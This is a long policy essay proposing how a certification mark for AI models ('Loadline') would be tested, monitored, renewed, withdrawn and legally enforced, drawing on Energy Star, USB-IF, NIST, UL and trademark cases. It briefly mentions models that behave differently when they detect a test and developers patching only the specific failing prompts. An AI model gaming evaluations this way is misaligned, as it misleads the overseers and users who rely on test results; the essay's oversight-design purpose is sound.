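How much access Loadline's laboratories need depends on which of the three hazards they are testing for. If customers can only reach a model online, black-box access is enough for much of the jailbreak testing, since an attacker would have nothing more. But in tests of whether a model will help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, a low score could mean that the model doesn't know how to help, or that it knows and refuses. The laboratory should therefore test one copy with the safeguards on, as customers will get it, and another with them off. If only the first copy scores low, the decision to grant the mark depends almost entirely on the jailbreak tests, and the laboratory should spend more time on those.

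The laboratory also has to test the final version. AISI could not do that after OpenAI repaired GPT-5.5's safeguards, and under Loadline's rules the developer would not have received the mark until somebody had. On the day of release, the laboratory could open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of the tests to check that it gets similar results. Energy Star has a comparable rule for retests. Certification bodies take products from shops or warehouses where they can, and may not let the manufacturer pick the sample. (Neither precaution would help with a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.)

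Developers have a serious objection to giving this much access. A copy of the model without safeguards is dangerous if it leaks, and a copy of the weights is very valuable to a thief. A laboratory could do most of its work on the developer's premises or through a connection the developer monitors, but then the developer can see what the laboratory is testing.

### Who approves the laboratories

Energy Star and USB-IF vet testing laboratories differently. For Energy Star, the EPA recognises accreditation bodies, which check the laboratories, so it doesn't have to inspect hundreds of them itself. USB-IF authorises each laboratory directly, for particular technologies and at a particular address, so a company can't get a USB certificate from a laboratory's branch office unless USB-IF has listed that office too.

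An AI certifier would do better to start with USB-IF's method, because there are few laboratories to approve. It could authorise each laboratory for specific hazards, since a team that is excellent at testing for cyberattacks may know very little about pathogens.

An outside accreditation body could still check whether a laboratory keeps good records and whether any developer owns a share of it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, already runs a voluntary accreditation programme that covered the laboratories testing Energy Star light bulbs. But accreditation works best when the accreditor can check that a laboratory follows a settled method. There isn't yet a settled method for finding jailbreaks, and a laboratory with excellent records might be bad at finding them.

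The certifier could assess testing laboratories by giving them all the same model, with several weaknesses that the certifier already knows about, and authorising only the laboratories that find most of them. It would have to repeat the test with new weaknesses every year or so, since the attacks that work on models keep changing.

### Publishing the standard and hiding the questions

GAO's investigators knew what figures to put on their forms because Energy Star published its limits. Publishing limits is still reasonable, since honest applicants need to know what they have to achieve, and the figures got through only because nobody measured anything.

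Besides its limits and scoring method, Loadline could publish the kinds of task in each evaluation, the number of attempts a model gets, and some examples from old tests. The current questions and answers would stay secret, like the hidden test in Pasfield's proposal.

The difficulty is that a laboratory has to show the questions to the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives a copy of every one. The certifier has three ways to deal with this:

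- It can make the developer promise in the licence not to store the questions or train on them. This is cheap, but a breach would be hard to detect.
- It can have the laboratory run the model on computers that the developer can't see into. This protects the questions, but the developer has to hand over the weights.
- It can use each question for one applicant only. This is the safest option, and the certifier has to keep paying experts to write new questions.

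With the third option, the certifier must also make sure a later set of questions isn't easier than an earlier one. It could test a few older models on both sets and adjust the limits if the scores differ.

Jailbreak testing depends less on keeping the questions secret, because good testers make up their attacks as they go. For these tests, the standard could publish how many people try, for how many hours, with what tools, and what counts as a success.

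Testers also need to be careful about when they report results. At first, DOE told manufacturers as soon as a model failed its initial spot check. Manufacturers often stopped making the model before DOE could buy more units to finish the tests, so DOE began delaying the notice. A laboratory that tested AI systems and reported each failure as it happened would have a similar problem, because the developer could patch the system against the particular prompts that had caused failures without fixing the underlying weakness.

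### Stopping developers from shopping for a lenient laboratory

USB-IF lets companies choose their laboratory and negotiate the price. In theory, a laboratory could attract customers by testing leniently. The risk seems tolerable for USB because the test specifications are detailed, many of the tests are measurements, and USB-IF reviews the data itself.

It would be much greater with AI. A laboratory that finds no jailbreak after two days might have found one after ten. A lenient laboratory doesn't have to falsify anything. It can just stop early, and its data will look clean. Testers also depend on developers for access to the next model, and Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI shows that a developer can simply leave a tester out. (There is no evidence that Anthropic did this to avoid a bad result.)

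Loadline could borrow USB-IF's habit of registering products before testing, but take the choice of laboratory away from the applicant. The procedure might be:

1. The developer registers the model version and pays the published fee to the certifier, which pays the laboratory.
2. The certifier draws a laboratory by lot from those authorised for the hazard, leaving out any with financial ties to the developer.
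3. The developer can object to one laboratory, in writing, for instance because its security is poor.
4. The laboratory sends its full report to the certifier, whether the model passes or fails.
5. If the developer withdraws partway through and applies again with the same version, the application goes back to the same laboratory.
6. The certifier has a second laboratory repeat some of the tests that models passed, without telling it the earlier result.

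The certifier should also order a repeat test before refusing an AI model that narrowly fails. Laboratories can wrongly fail a product as well as wrongly pass one. Of the 44 appliance models that did badly in DOE's spot checks, 12 met the standard when DOE tested more units. An AI model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so one failed run may not show that the model falls short of the standard.

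A lottery among only two or three laboratories doesn't add much independence. If one of them closes or falls out with the certifier, there may be nobody left to do the second test. In the first few years, the certifier might need to employ some testers of its own, even though that is the most expensive option.

All this would take weeks, and developers would press the certifier to finish before their launch dates. Certifiers can also hurry when the applicant isn't pressing them. While GAO's investigators were applying for their imaginary monitor, Energy Star urged them to send in the details quickly so that the monitor could be listed in time for the 2009 holiday season. A certifier that can't finish in time should let the developer launch without the mark and add it later.

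## Keeping control as certified models change

A developer that earns the Loadline mark will keep changing its model. Within a few months it may make a cheaper copy, rewrite the model's instructions or loosen a safeguard that annoys customers, and eventually it will release a replacement. The certifier has to decide which of these can still carry the mark, and it can lose the mark's registration if it doesn't control how the mark is used.

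The Lanham Act doesn't define "control". A federal appeals court worked out a definition in a dispute over plastic pipe fittings.

### Midwest's case against UL

Midwest Plastic Fabricators made PVC fittings and elbows for electrical conduit and used the UL mark on them under a contract with UL. It petitioned to cancel two of UL's registrations. The USPTO's appeal board refused, and the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Midwest Plastic Fabricators, Inc. v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc.* (1990).

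Midwest argued that UL let people use the mark for purposes other than certifying. It said UL's president had testified that the mark was the manufacturer's declaration, not UL's, that a product met UL's standards. Midwest reasoned that if UL declared nothing, the mark wasn't certifying anything. The court thought Midwest had confused who used the mark with what it was used for. The statute doesn't require UL to test every item itself or to make the declaration, and a mark that a manufacturer applies can still certify. Midwest had no evidence that anybody used UL's marks as trademarks or service marks.

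A developer will likewise post the Loadline mark on its own release page. After this case, the certifier can safely write into the licence that whenever a developer displays the mark, it is declaring that the model is still the version that passed.

Midwest also argued that UL had lost control of the mark. It cited impact tests by a professor at Case Western Reserve University, in which some PVC elbows with the UL mark had failed. The board gave the tests little weight because they didn't account for the elbows' age and exposure to sunlight, both of which make PVC brittle. UL's standard for elbows didn't require an impact test anyway. Midwest's stronger evidence was that one of its competitors, National Pipe Company, had made conduit with counterfeit UL marks.

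The court held that "control" means reasonable control, because absolute control would be impossible. A certifier must do what is practicable in its circumstances to keep the mark from misleading buyers, and it has an active duty to monitor the companies that use the mark rather than wait for complaints. The court added that a certifier's failure to control its mark might mislead people more than an ordinary trademark owner's would, because the registration of a certification mark contains specific statements about the goods.

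UL kept its registrations despite the counterfeits because the problem was limited and UL had responded firmly. UL's own staff took over the inspections at National and checked all of the conduit, although UL had promised only representative sampling in its registrations. The board accepted that UL's procedures weren't foolproof and knew of no rule requiring them to be.

The precedent favors certifiers, but it has limits. Midwest had the burden of proof, and the court asked only whether the board had made a clear error. It therefore upheld the finding that UL had done enough, without deciding the minimum a certifier must do. The court also left open whether a certifier that lost control over one class of goods could lose its registration for that class alone. An AI certifier that monitored online models closely but neglected downloadable ones might risk losing its whole registration.

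### Inspecting a data centre

In 1987 UL employed about 500 inspectors at more than 200 centres. They made about 438,000 inspections in about 38,900 factories, and UL issued over 9 billion labels covering about 12,500 different products.

That is roughly 11 visits a year to the average factory, and three or four per inspector each working day. UL issued more than 20,000 labels for every visit its inspectors made, so they can't have looked at more than a small share of the labelled goods and were mostly checking places and procedures.

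Much of UL's remaining control came from its contract with manufacturers. A manufacturer had to order its labels through UL from an authorised printer, run its own testing programme and let the inspectors in. An inspector who found a departure from UL's requirements issued a notice, and the manufacturer couldn't ship the affected products until it had fixed the problem. Inspectors could allow minor variations that didn't affect safety, and the court found no fault with this.

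A monthly visit to a data centre would achieve much less. The inspector would see racks of computers, and the developer could replace the model that afternoon without moving anything. But a certifier can watch an online model in ways that UL couldn't watch a pipe factory:

- It can send the model test prompts every day from ordinary customer accounts.
- It can require the developer to log every change to the model's weights, instructions and safeguards, and to give notice before making one.
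- It can arrive unannounced and compare the log with what is running. For the weights, it can use a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file that changes if anybody alters the file.
- It can keep the image of the mark on its own server, so that developers' pages only link to it and the certifier can switch it off. This does the job of UL's authorised printer.

The court's test depends on what is practicable, so a judge would probably expect more checks per product from Loadline than from UL. Loadline might have ten certified models to watch, compared with UL's 12,500 products, and a day of automated prompts costs little. A certifier would struggle to defend checking each model once a year as reasonable.

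Daily test prompts can catch only some changes. If a weakened safeguard lets through one harmful request in 1,000, a certifier that sends 1,000 such requests a day has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure that day. It would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance. The certifier would notice within minutes if a safeguard were switched off completely, but it might never find a weakness against one unusual kind of attack, because it would have to think of that attack first. Developers also sometimes serve different versions to different customers at the same time to compare them, and a few test accounts could miss one.

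The certifier therefore depends heavily on the developer's log and advance notices. If it caught a developer leaving changes out of the log, it could do as UL did with National and test every version itself, at the developer's expense, instead of relying on notices.

### When a similar product can skip the tests

A certifier that demanded a full set of tests after every small change would probably lose many of its authorised users. USB-IF has a procedure to avoid this, called qualification by similarity. A company that makes a new product much like one of its certified products can ask USB-IF to certify the new one with few tests or none.

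A USB-IF certificate covers one exact name, model number and revision number, and USB-IF doesn't regard a product with a slightly different number as certified. A company can't use a placeholder in the number to cover a whole product family, so it has to submit each variant. USB-IF asks for up to 14 business days to process a request.

USB-IF decides whether the differences are "significant", and no laboratory may do so on its behalf. It admits that the term is sometimes debatable. USB-IF gives the final say to its compliance review board, which reports to its directors. USB-IF also publishes examples to guide applicants:

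| Usually no new test | Usually a new test |
|---|---|
| A new colour or new packaging | Any change to the part of the circuit board that handles USB |
| New firmware (built-in software) in a separate module that has nothing to do with USB | Added USB functions |
| A different microcontroller that is already certified, on the same board with the same firmware | A redesigned chip |
| Removal of a self-contained feature | |

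USB-IF can also order some of the tests. The company then has 90 days to take the product to an authorised laboratory, which checks that the product matches the drawings USB-IF approved. If the product fails any test, it must go through the full programme, and USB-IF may also audit the original product at the company's expense.

Two rules stop a series of small changes from adding up to a large one. The company must compare the new product with one that went through full testing, and can't use another product that got in by similarity. For most products, the original must also be no more than two years old. (USB-IF waives both rules for connectors and cables because they are so simple.)

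The company remains responsible for making sure that the products it ships match the samples. If a USB-IF audit finds a discrepancy, USB-IF can require a new test, revoke the certification or take legal action.

The Qi mark for wireless chargers has stricter rules. A product can skip the tests only if it is technically identical to a certified one and has exactly the same shape, according to the Wireless Power Consortium's *Re-branding identical products*. The company can change only the colour, printing, brand name and type number.

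Encryption software is a closer comparison with AI, because its makers keep updating it. The United States and Canada jointly validate cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that do the encrypting. The *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, lists twelve kinds of submission, from a corrected contact address to a completely new module. If a vendor changes code that it considers irrelevant to security, an accredited laboratory must independently confirm that the code is irrelevant and run some tests on the new version. If the change produces different program files for different products, the laboratory must test each file.

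An AI certifier should follow NIST on this point and not rely on the developer's opinion that a change is minor. Software engineers can often show that two parts of a program don't affect each other, but a model's abilities aren't separated that way, so a change meant to make the model more polite could also make it easier to jailbreak.

### Six changes to one certified model

Suppose Loadline has certified a model called Tern 3, which its developer sells over the internet with its safeguards switched on. The register lists the model's name and version, the fingerprint of its weights, its system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) and its safeguards. The developer and its customers then make six changes.

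| Change | Effect on the mark | What the certifier requires |
|---|---|---|
| A compressed copy | Needs a partial re-test | All the jailbreak tests and a sample of the others |
| A new system prompt | Carries over after a short check | An automated comparison with the old version |
| A weakened safeguard | Lapses at once | All the tests for every hazard the safeguard covered |
| A customer's fine-tuned copy | Lapses for that copy | Full tests, if the customer applies for its own mark |
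| A downloadable copy of the weights | Lapses for that copy | Full tests with the safeguards removed |
| A successor, Tern 4 | Doesn't carry over | Full tests |

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, so that it runs faster and more cheaply. The compressed copy resembles a USB product with a feature removed, which USB-IF usually allows, and it is probably no better than the original at helping with a cyberattack. But nobody chose what the compression would remove, and the copy may refuse less often. Its weights are also a different file with a different fingerprint, so NIST's rule about separate program files suggests that the copy should be tested. It would need its own entry in the register and couldn't carry the mark until it passed.

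**New system prompt.** Updating the date or company slogan in a system prompt is trivial, but removing an instruction not to discuss dangerous pathogens matters a great deal. The certifier can't always tell how much an edit matters by reading it, so it should run a few thousand prompts through the model with both the old and new system prompts before the change takes effect. If the results are the same within normal variation, the model keeps its mark. If they differ, or if the edit touches an instruction about one of the three hazards, the laboratory repeats the tests for the affected hazard.

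Companies that build applications on Tern 3 write system prompts too, and Loadline can't check them all. The original jailbreak tests should therefore include attacks that come through a customer's prompt.

If the developer relaxes a filter on biology questions because it keeps blocking students, the laboratory's results no longer describe what customers get, since the filter was one of the safeguards it tested. The mark should lapse on the day of the change, even if the developer had good reasons for it. The developer could keep the mark by leaving the certified version on sale and offering the relaxed one under another name to approved customers. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos would need separate entries for the same reason.

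The rule should be different for changes that strengthen a safeguard. A developer that finds a jailbreak ought to fix it that day, and it would hesitate if the repair meant losing the mark. Loadline could let the mark carry over while a laboratory tests the repair, and require a result within, say, two weeks. The laboratory would also have to check that the repair hadn't created a new weakness.

Fine-tuning is extra training on a customer's own data, for instance to teach Tern 3 a bank's way of answering letters. This may weaken the model's refusals, even if the customer didn't intend it, and the developer may never see the data, so neither Loadline nor the developer can vouch for the result. The bank is allowed to say that it uses a model derived from Tern 3, but not to show the mark on its fine-tuned copy.

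A cloud company that resells Tern 3 without altering the model or its safeguards is in a better position. NIST lets a company put its own brand on a validated module if a laboratory confirms that the rebranded module is identical to the original and the original maker agrees in writing. Loadline could do the same and list each reseller separately in its register.

If the developer later publishes the weights of Tern 3, the online results don't apply to the downloadable copy, because the laboratory got them with the developer's filters switched on. The downloadable copy could earn its own mark if it met the limits with the safeguards removed, which would be much harder. Loadline should then publish the file's fingerprint so that users can confirm they have the certified version. The mark would lapse for any copy whose owner changed the weights.

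A successor such as Tern 4 needs full tests because it is a different model, even if the developer advertises it as an improved Tern 3. Developers can also hide a change of model by offering customers a name such as "Tern Latest" and quietly changing which version it refers to. USB-IF's ban on placeholder numbers would exclude such names, and Loadline should exclude them too.

Minor releases such as Tern 3.1, made with a little more training, fall in between. Loadline could accept a partial re-test for these but should compare each one with the last fully tested version. Otherwise Tern 3.6 could differ greatly from Tern 3 although no single step looked significant. Two years is too long to keep comparing against the same version, and six months seems more reasonable.

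### Expiry dates

The mark should expire even if the model doesn't change, because attackers find new methods. Tern 3 might resist every jailbreak known in January and fail against one published in June. Its score on the other tests can also rise if people find better ways to use it.

NIST's validations normally last five years, or two if issued under a quicker interim procedure. Appliances don't face new attacks, so ENERGY STAR can rely on spot checks. Certification bodies re-test 5% to 20% of products each year, depending on the category, and brand owners pay for the tests. ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products* counts a family of related models as one product.

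Loadline would certify few enough models to re-test them all. It could start with a six-month limit and change it after seeing how many models fail their second round of tests. The six-month figure is a guess, since there is no record yet of how quickly such results go out of date. A new edition of the standard should give existing users a fixed period, perhaps three months, to pass the new tests.

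The register needs different words for marks that have expired and marks that the certifier has withdrawn. NIST moves a cryptographic module's validation to "historical" when it passes its end date or relies on an encryption method that NIST no longer approves. Federal agencies may then decide for themselves whether to keep using the module. NIST marks a validation "revoked" for reasons such as a security flaw or false information in the application, and nobody may cite a revoked certificate as evidence of compliance. In an AI register, an old model that its developer no longer re-tests would be "expired", and a model that failed would be "withdrawn".

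### Re-checks that TRUSTe missed

A certifier also has to keep its own promises about re-checks. TRUSTe, an American company, had offered privacy seals to websites since 1997, and its published requirements included annual recertification for companies with a seal. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2015), TRUSTe did not carry out the annual review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013, a count that could include the same company more than once. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, called the problems isolated and said the company had done the reviews in most cases.

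The reviews were supposed to find changes that make an old certificate misleading, such as a website starting to collect more personal data, changing owners or beginning to rely on advertising. TRUSTe required its clients to display a clickable seal that linked to a page on TRUSTe's own site with the client's name and the seal's validity dates. Visitors could use the page to check that a seal was genuine, but not to find out whether anybody had reviewed the website that year.

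The FTC announced a settlement in November 2014. It had also charged TRUSTe with letting clients continue to describe it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented in part, but all five commissioners supported the charge over missed reviews. *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny* (2014) called that charge "of paramount importance". TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015), it paid $200,000 and may not misrepresent how, or how often, it reviews companies. The order runs until at least 2035.

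The payment comes to less than $200 for each missed review, which may well be less than the reviews would have cost. Future violations would cost up to $16,000 each. The agency took action because TRUSTe had said it would check its clients every year and didn't always do so. The FTC didn't allege that the unreviewed websites had broken TRUSTe's privacy rules, or that certifiers must do yearly checks.

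Loadline could avoid the same trouble by promising less, but the mark would then be worth less. A better protection is to have each entry in the register show the date of the last test and expire automatically unless a laboratory has filed a new report. If the certifier forgot a re-test, the developer would lose its mark and complain at once. TRUSTe's clients had no such reason to complain, because they kept their seals whether or not TRUSTe rechecked them.

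### Suspending and withdrawing the mark

Some problems must be dealt with before the expiry date. The licence should require the developer to tell Loadline within two days if it learns of a successful jailbreak in one of the three hazards, a safeguard that stopped working, or theft of the weights. ENERGY STAR's *Disqualification Procedures* (2018) gives certification bodies the same two days to report a failed test to the EPA. Loadline would also need an address where outside researchers could report jailbreaks, because developers won't find them all.

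When NIST hears of a flaw in a validated module, it investigates with its Canadian partner and the laboratory. They can revoke the validation, add a warning to the public listing or do nothing. They may also tell the laboratory's accreditor that the testing may have fallen short. Loadline should also alert accreditors, since a jailbreak that an amateur finds in an hour casts doubt on a laboratory that missed it in two weeks of testing.

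NIST is more lenient with vendors that report flaws themselves. It may leave the module on the active list while the vendor works on a correction, depending on how severe the flaw is. AI developers need a similar incentive to report flaws, because otherwise the developer that looks hardest for weaknesses in its own model would be the most likely to lose the mark.

Energy Star gives a company plenty of time to object:

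1. The EPA looks at the failed test and can drop the matter if the cause was a clerical error or the product missed the standard by a trivial amount.
2. Otherwise it notifies the brand owner, who has 20 days to dispute the result.
3. The EPA reviews the evidence, orders more tests if it needs them, and decides.
4. A brand owner that loses the dispute can appeal again and submit new information.

This is reasonable for a refrigerator, because a wrong label for a few more weeks means some buyers use a little more electricity. Twenty days is too long to leave the mark on a model that is giving strangers usable help with a biological weapon. Loadline should suspend the mark on such a model before hearing objections. To protect the developer from false reports, including those from rivals, one of Loadline's laboratories should reproduce the problem on the version on sale before the suspension,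 which might take a day. People who had no part in the suspension would then decide the developer's appeal within a fixed time. For less urgent problems, Loadline could hear objections first, as Energy Star does.

Suspending one model may affect others. If a laboratory breaks a filter that the developer also uses on four other certified models, Loadline has to check all five. ENERGY STAR (2016) told certification bodies in a training session that one failed test may affect every model in a certified family.

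A company whose product Energy Star disqualifies must immediately stop shipping labelled units, remove the label from its website and marketing, and cover or remove the labels on units it still controls. It can't do much about refrigerators already in people's kitchens. A mark is easier to withdraw from an online model, since the developer can take it off the release page and the certifier can switch off the mark's image. Downloaded models pose the same problem as the refrigerators, because people will keep their copies, and perhaps saved pages showing the mark, long after Loadline has withdrawn it.

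The public notice therefore has to be easy to find. Energy Star removes a disqualified product from its certified list, adds it to a separate public list, and sends notices every two weeks to utilities that ask for them. Loadline should leave the entry in the register, marked "suspended" or "withdrawn", with the date and the reason. The reason could name the hazard and the test the model failed without describing how to repeat the jailbreak. Companies that have built products on the model could sign up for same-day email notices, since they may need to switch models or add their own safeguards.

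The developer may then repair the model and apply again. Energy Star never certifies a new product under the model number of a disqualified one. If a company changed a product but kept its number, the order to remove the labels covers every unit with that number, including units made before the change. Loadline should likewise require a new version name for the repaired model, so that nobody who looks up the old name finds a clean record.

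## Acting against counterfeit and unauthorised marks

Loadline's rules on re-tests and withdrawal bind only the developers that have signed its licence, and some of them will break the rules. Other developers will use the mark without applying for it. Loadline can't ignore either group, because a company that wants the registration cancelled can cite counterfeits that Loadline left uncorrected, as Midwest did against UL. The remedy depends on the kind of misuse.

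| Misuse | Example | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| A copied mark on an untested model | A developer that never applied puts the three bars and line on its release page | A counterfeiting claim, and prosecution if the developer knew what it was doing |
| A mark on the wrong version | Tern 3's developer puts the mark on a compressed copy that no laboratory has tested | Claims for breach of licence and infringement, and perhaps counterfeiting |
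| A mark kept after withdrawal | Loadline withdraws Tern 3's mark, and the developer leaves it up | A claim for breach of licence, and a court order to remove the mark |
| A lookalike seal | A rival certifier sells a seal with three bars under a wavy line | An infringement claim |
| A true mark with an inflated caption | Tern 3's release page shows the genuine mark above the words "Loadline Gold: safe for hospitals" | Claims for breach of licence and infringement |

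Infringement means using a registered mark, or something close to it, in a way that is likely to confuse buyers. Counterfeiting is narrower and carries heavier penalties. The sign must match the registered mark almost exactly and, under section 45, must also be "spurious". A mark can be spurious even if its user is a paying customer of the certifier, as in the case of an importer of gas canisters.

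### The butane canisters

ICCS, a company in Los Angeles, imported butane canisters made by its affiliate One Jung Can. UL had tested One Jung's MEGA-1 canister in 2001 and let it carry the UL mark. A 2015 contract let ICCS sell the same canister under its own brand names with the UL mark. ICCS had to ask UL before using each name, and UL had to agree that any differences from the MEGA-1 were superficial. By January 2017 UL had listed one ICCS model, US BUTANE, in its online directory.

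The trial court's opinion, *ICCS USA Corporation v. The United States* (Barnett, 2018), gives the dates of what happened next:

1. On January 19, 2017, ICCS imported 56,616 canisters with a PREMIUM label and the UL mark. It had not asked UL to approve PREMIUM. Customs put a hold on the shipment.
2. On January 30, Customs released the canisters.
3. On February 8, UL added PREMIUM to its directory, having approved a late request from ICCS.
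4. On February 23, Customs ordered ICCS to return the whole shipment.
5. ICCS returned 29,008 canisters, which Customs seized in April. The other 27,608 had presumably gone to buyers, and Customs charged ICCS $41,412 for them, or $1.50 each.

PREMIUM had been in the directory for 15 days when Customs demanded the canisters back. ICCS went to court over the 27,608 canisters. The government offered to concede the case if UL stated in writing that it didn't object to retroactive use of the mark, but UL refused. Its representative said a waiver would let other companies copy the mark "with impunity", because they could still save the goods if Customs caught them.

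ICCS lost its case and then its appeal, *ICCS USA Corporation v. United States* (Chen, 2020). Nobody disputed that the mark on the canisters was identical to UL's, so the Federal Circuit only had to decide whether it was spurious, which the court took to mean false. A buyer who saw the mark on the day of import would have thought UL had already certified PREMIUM, although UL had not yet done so.

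ICCS argued that PREMIUM was physically the same canister as the MEGA-1. The court replied that the contract left that judgement to UL, and that Customs could not be expected to make it at the port. UL's later approval made no difference, because the legal test applies at the time of import. ICCS also said that it was a licensed importer, not a "rogue actor", but its intentions didn't matter either.

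This is a harsh result for what may have been a paperwork mistake. The court called the goods potentially dangerous, but its opinion mentions no defect in them, and UL approved the model less than three weeks after they arrived. UL still had a good reason to refuse to backdate its approval. If certifiers backdated approvals, the cheapest plan for an importer would be to use the mark first and apply only if caught. Loadline should refuse to backdate for the same reason, so that even if the compressed copy of Tern 3 passes its tests in March, its mark in February still counts as false.

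### The wrong factory and the wrong part

The Federal Circuit relied on an earlier case from Chicago. Judge Coffey of the Seventh Circuit recounts that Customs seized 4,500 clock radios from Abbey Manufacturing on February 28, 1998, because of their UL marks. Abbey had a valid contract with UL. The contract had once listed a factory in China, which Abbey had paid UL to inspect, but it later covered only a factory in Chicago, and UL stopped visiting the Chinese one. Abbey kept importing Chinese-made radios with the mark, and in 2000 the Seventh Circuit upheld the forfeiture.

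The company that runs an AI model is the closest equivalent to a factory, and Loadline lists each reseller separately. If a cloud company leaves the register but keeps offering Tern 3 with the mark, the model may be identical to the one that passed. However, Loadline is no longer checking that company's copy, just as UL was no longer inspecting the Chinese factory.

In a third case, Antec imported computer towers (cases with a power supply inside) from Taiwan. UL had allowed its mark for components, a reversed "UR", on the power supplies, but Antec printed it on the box, above a drawing of the whole tower. In *United States v. 10,510 Packaged Computer Towers* (Legge, 2001), a federal judge in California held that the mark was counterfeit because, on the box, it suggested that UL had tested the entire tower. Antec's president said that the buyers were specialists who would not be misled, but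 he had no evidence from any of them. A tutoring company that put the Loadline symbol on its application because the application runs on Tern 3 would make the same mistake.

### A gap for authorised users

All three cases were about customs seizures, where section 45's general definition of a counterfeit applies. The heavier civil and criminal penalties apply to a "counterfeit mark", which both the civil and the criminal statute define more narrowly. Two limits in that definition matter for AI.

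The first is an exception in the U.S. Code for producers that had permission, at the time of production, to use the mark on that type of goods or services. According to *Trademark Counterfeiting*, an archived page of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, Congress wanted to exclude "overrun goods", the extra units that a licensed factory makes beyond its order. But Tern 3's developer might argue that Loadline had authorised it to use the mark on AI models, and that the untested compressed copy is the same type of product. Loadline's licence should therefore state that permission covers a single named version and that every other version is a different type of product. A court might not accept this definition, but Loadline could then still sue for infringement and breach of licence.

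The exception could also protect copies of a downloadable model that the developer made before Loadline withdrew the mark. It probably wouldn't protect an online model, since the developer provides the service anew each day, including after the withdrawal.

The second limit is that the owner must have registered the mark for the goods or services in question. The Department of Justice gives the example of a mark registered only for typewriters. If somebody puts it on typewriter paper, it isn't a counterfeit mark, although the owner may have other civil claims. The same condition applies to the stronger civil remedies, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *An Overview of Legal Remedies Against the Trafficking in Goods*. If Loadline had registered only in Class A, for goods, a developer that put a perfect copy of the mark on an online chatbot could argue that the copy wasn't counterfeit.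 This is the best reason to register in Class B, for services, as well.

### What a court can order

In civil cases, American courts can order a defendant to stop using a mark. They can also let marshals seize goods, and they can award money. *Keeping Promises* (Heavner and Segers, 2025) describes how certifiers have fared with each of these remedies.

UL's case against Space Chariot is the clearest example of a copied mark. The company's website claimed that all its hoverboards were "UL CE FCC RoHS Safety Certified" when UL had no standard for hoverboards. UL sent a warning letter in April 2016, sued in November, and asked the judge to have the boards seized before Space Chariot knew about the case. The judge refused because UL had no evidence that the company would hide or destroy them and hadn't shown that it would suffer immediate harm, but temporarily barred Space Chariot from using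 the mark. Heavner and Segers think UL would probably have got the seizure if it had tested the boards and found them dangerous.

Marshals have nothing useful to seize when a model is online, but an order to take down the mark does the same job. Loadline should still follow the advice about testing, because the judge has a reason to act that week if Loadline's laboratory jailbreaks the falsely marked model in an afternoon.

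A certifier has an easier case against a former authorised user. USA-Halal Chamber of Commerce, which certifies meat as complying with Islamic law, withdrew its mark from Best Choice Meats in 2018 because the company hadn't sent in its monthly production reports. After the Chamber sued, Best Choice removed the mark from its website but not from its packaging. Before any trial, the judge ordered the company to stop using the mark, even though it would have to recall and repackage meat. The Chamber had to post a $95,000 bond in case it later lost. An AI developer can delete an image from a web page at almost no cost, so its hardship argument would be much weaker, and Loadline's bond should be smaller.

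Certifiers have also won cases involving services rather than goods. Adkins, who made artificial eyes, let his professional certification lapse, went on calling himself certified and forged a certificate when a Medicare inspector visited. The court issued a permanent order against him even though he said he no longer wanted anything to do with the certifying board. Cox, a radiologic technologist, misrepresented his certification to an employer while it was suspended, settled the resulting lawsuit, and then did it again. He had to pay the certifier's legal fees of $14,215. Because these cases concerned services, a certifier should be able to get the same orders against the provider of an online model.

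Money is a weaker remedy, because a certifier rarely loses sales when somebody copies its mark, and it is hard to work out how much of the copier's profit came from the mark. The U.S. Code lets the owner of a counterfeited mark choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. They run from $1,000 to $200,000 per counterfeit mark per type of goods or services, and up to $2 million if the counterfeiting was wilful. Space Chariot had to pay $1 million, because the judge thought $2 million would be a windfall for UL. American Energy Products, which put the UL mark on its butane canisters before UL had finished certifying them, had to pay $500,000, about four times the profit it admitted.

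These sums would hurt a small company, but the limit applies to each type of product, however many customers buy it. If a large developer falsely put both Loadline's name and its symbol on a model offered online and for download, a court might count two marks and two types of product, which would cap the award at $8 million. For a developer with hundreds of millions of users, the court order and the embarrassment would matter far more than the damages.

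### Lookalikes and captions

A lookalike seal may not be close enough to count as a counterfeit. Sparkman and Berman (2023) argue that courts have developed the test for counterfeiting much less fully than the test for infringement, so a certifier would take a risk by relying on a counterfeiting claim alone. Legge was generous to UL in finding the printed words "UL ... approved" substantially indistinguishable from the letters UL in a circle, but he didn't need to rely on that, because the reversed "UR" was enough. On his reasoning, "Loadline approved" in plain type might be a counterfeit of the symbol. Loadline is safer because it has registered its name separately.

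To prove infringement, Loadline needs to show only that buyers are likely to be confused. In the "Master CISSP" case, the trial judge thought it "hard to imagine" that somebody who really held a certificate could infringe the mark by using it. The appeals court disagreed, because buyers can also be confused about what the certifier has approved. Dorsey & Whitney's *How to Infringe a Certification Mark* (2016) lists the court's examples of infringement, which include a rival certifier adopting a confusingly similar mark, and a company building somebody's certification mark into its own product's brand, even if the product contains certified ingredients.

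A disclaimer may not protect a company that overstates what a mark certifies. Mondaq's *Eight Is Not Enough* describes a training company whose advertisements said that the certifier did not endorse its classes. The disclaimer didn't end the lawsuit, although the appeals court didn't find that anybody had been confused. "Loadline Gold: safe for hospitals" should be an easier case, because Loadline has no Gold level and doesn't test for anything related to hospitals. The licence should also require Loadline's approval for any words beside the mark, so that Loadline can suspend the mark within a day, without waiting for a court, if a company uses unapproved words.

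### Criminal charges

*Trafficking in counterfeit goods or services* (18 U.S.C. § 2320) makes it a crime to intentionally sell goods or services while knowingly using a counterfeit mark on them. For a first offence, a person can get up to ten years in prison and a $2 million fine, and a company can be fined up to $5 million. The maximum prison sentence rises to 20 years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury, and to life if they cause death. Penalties are also heavier for some counterfeit goods and services meant for military or national security use, which could matter to a company selling a falsely marked model to the armed forces.

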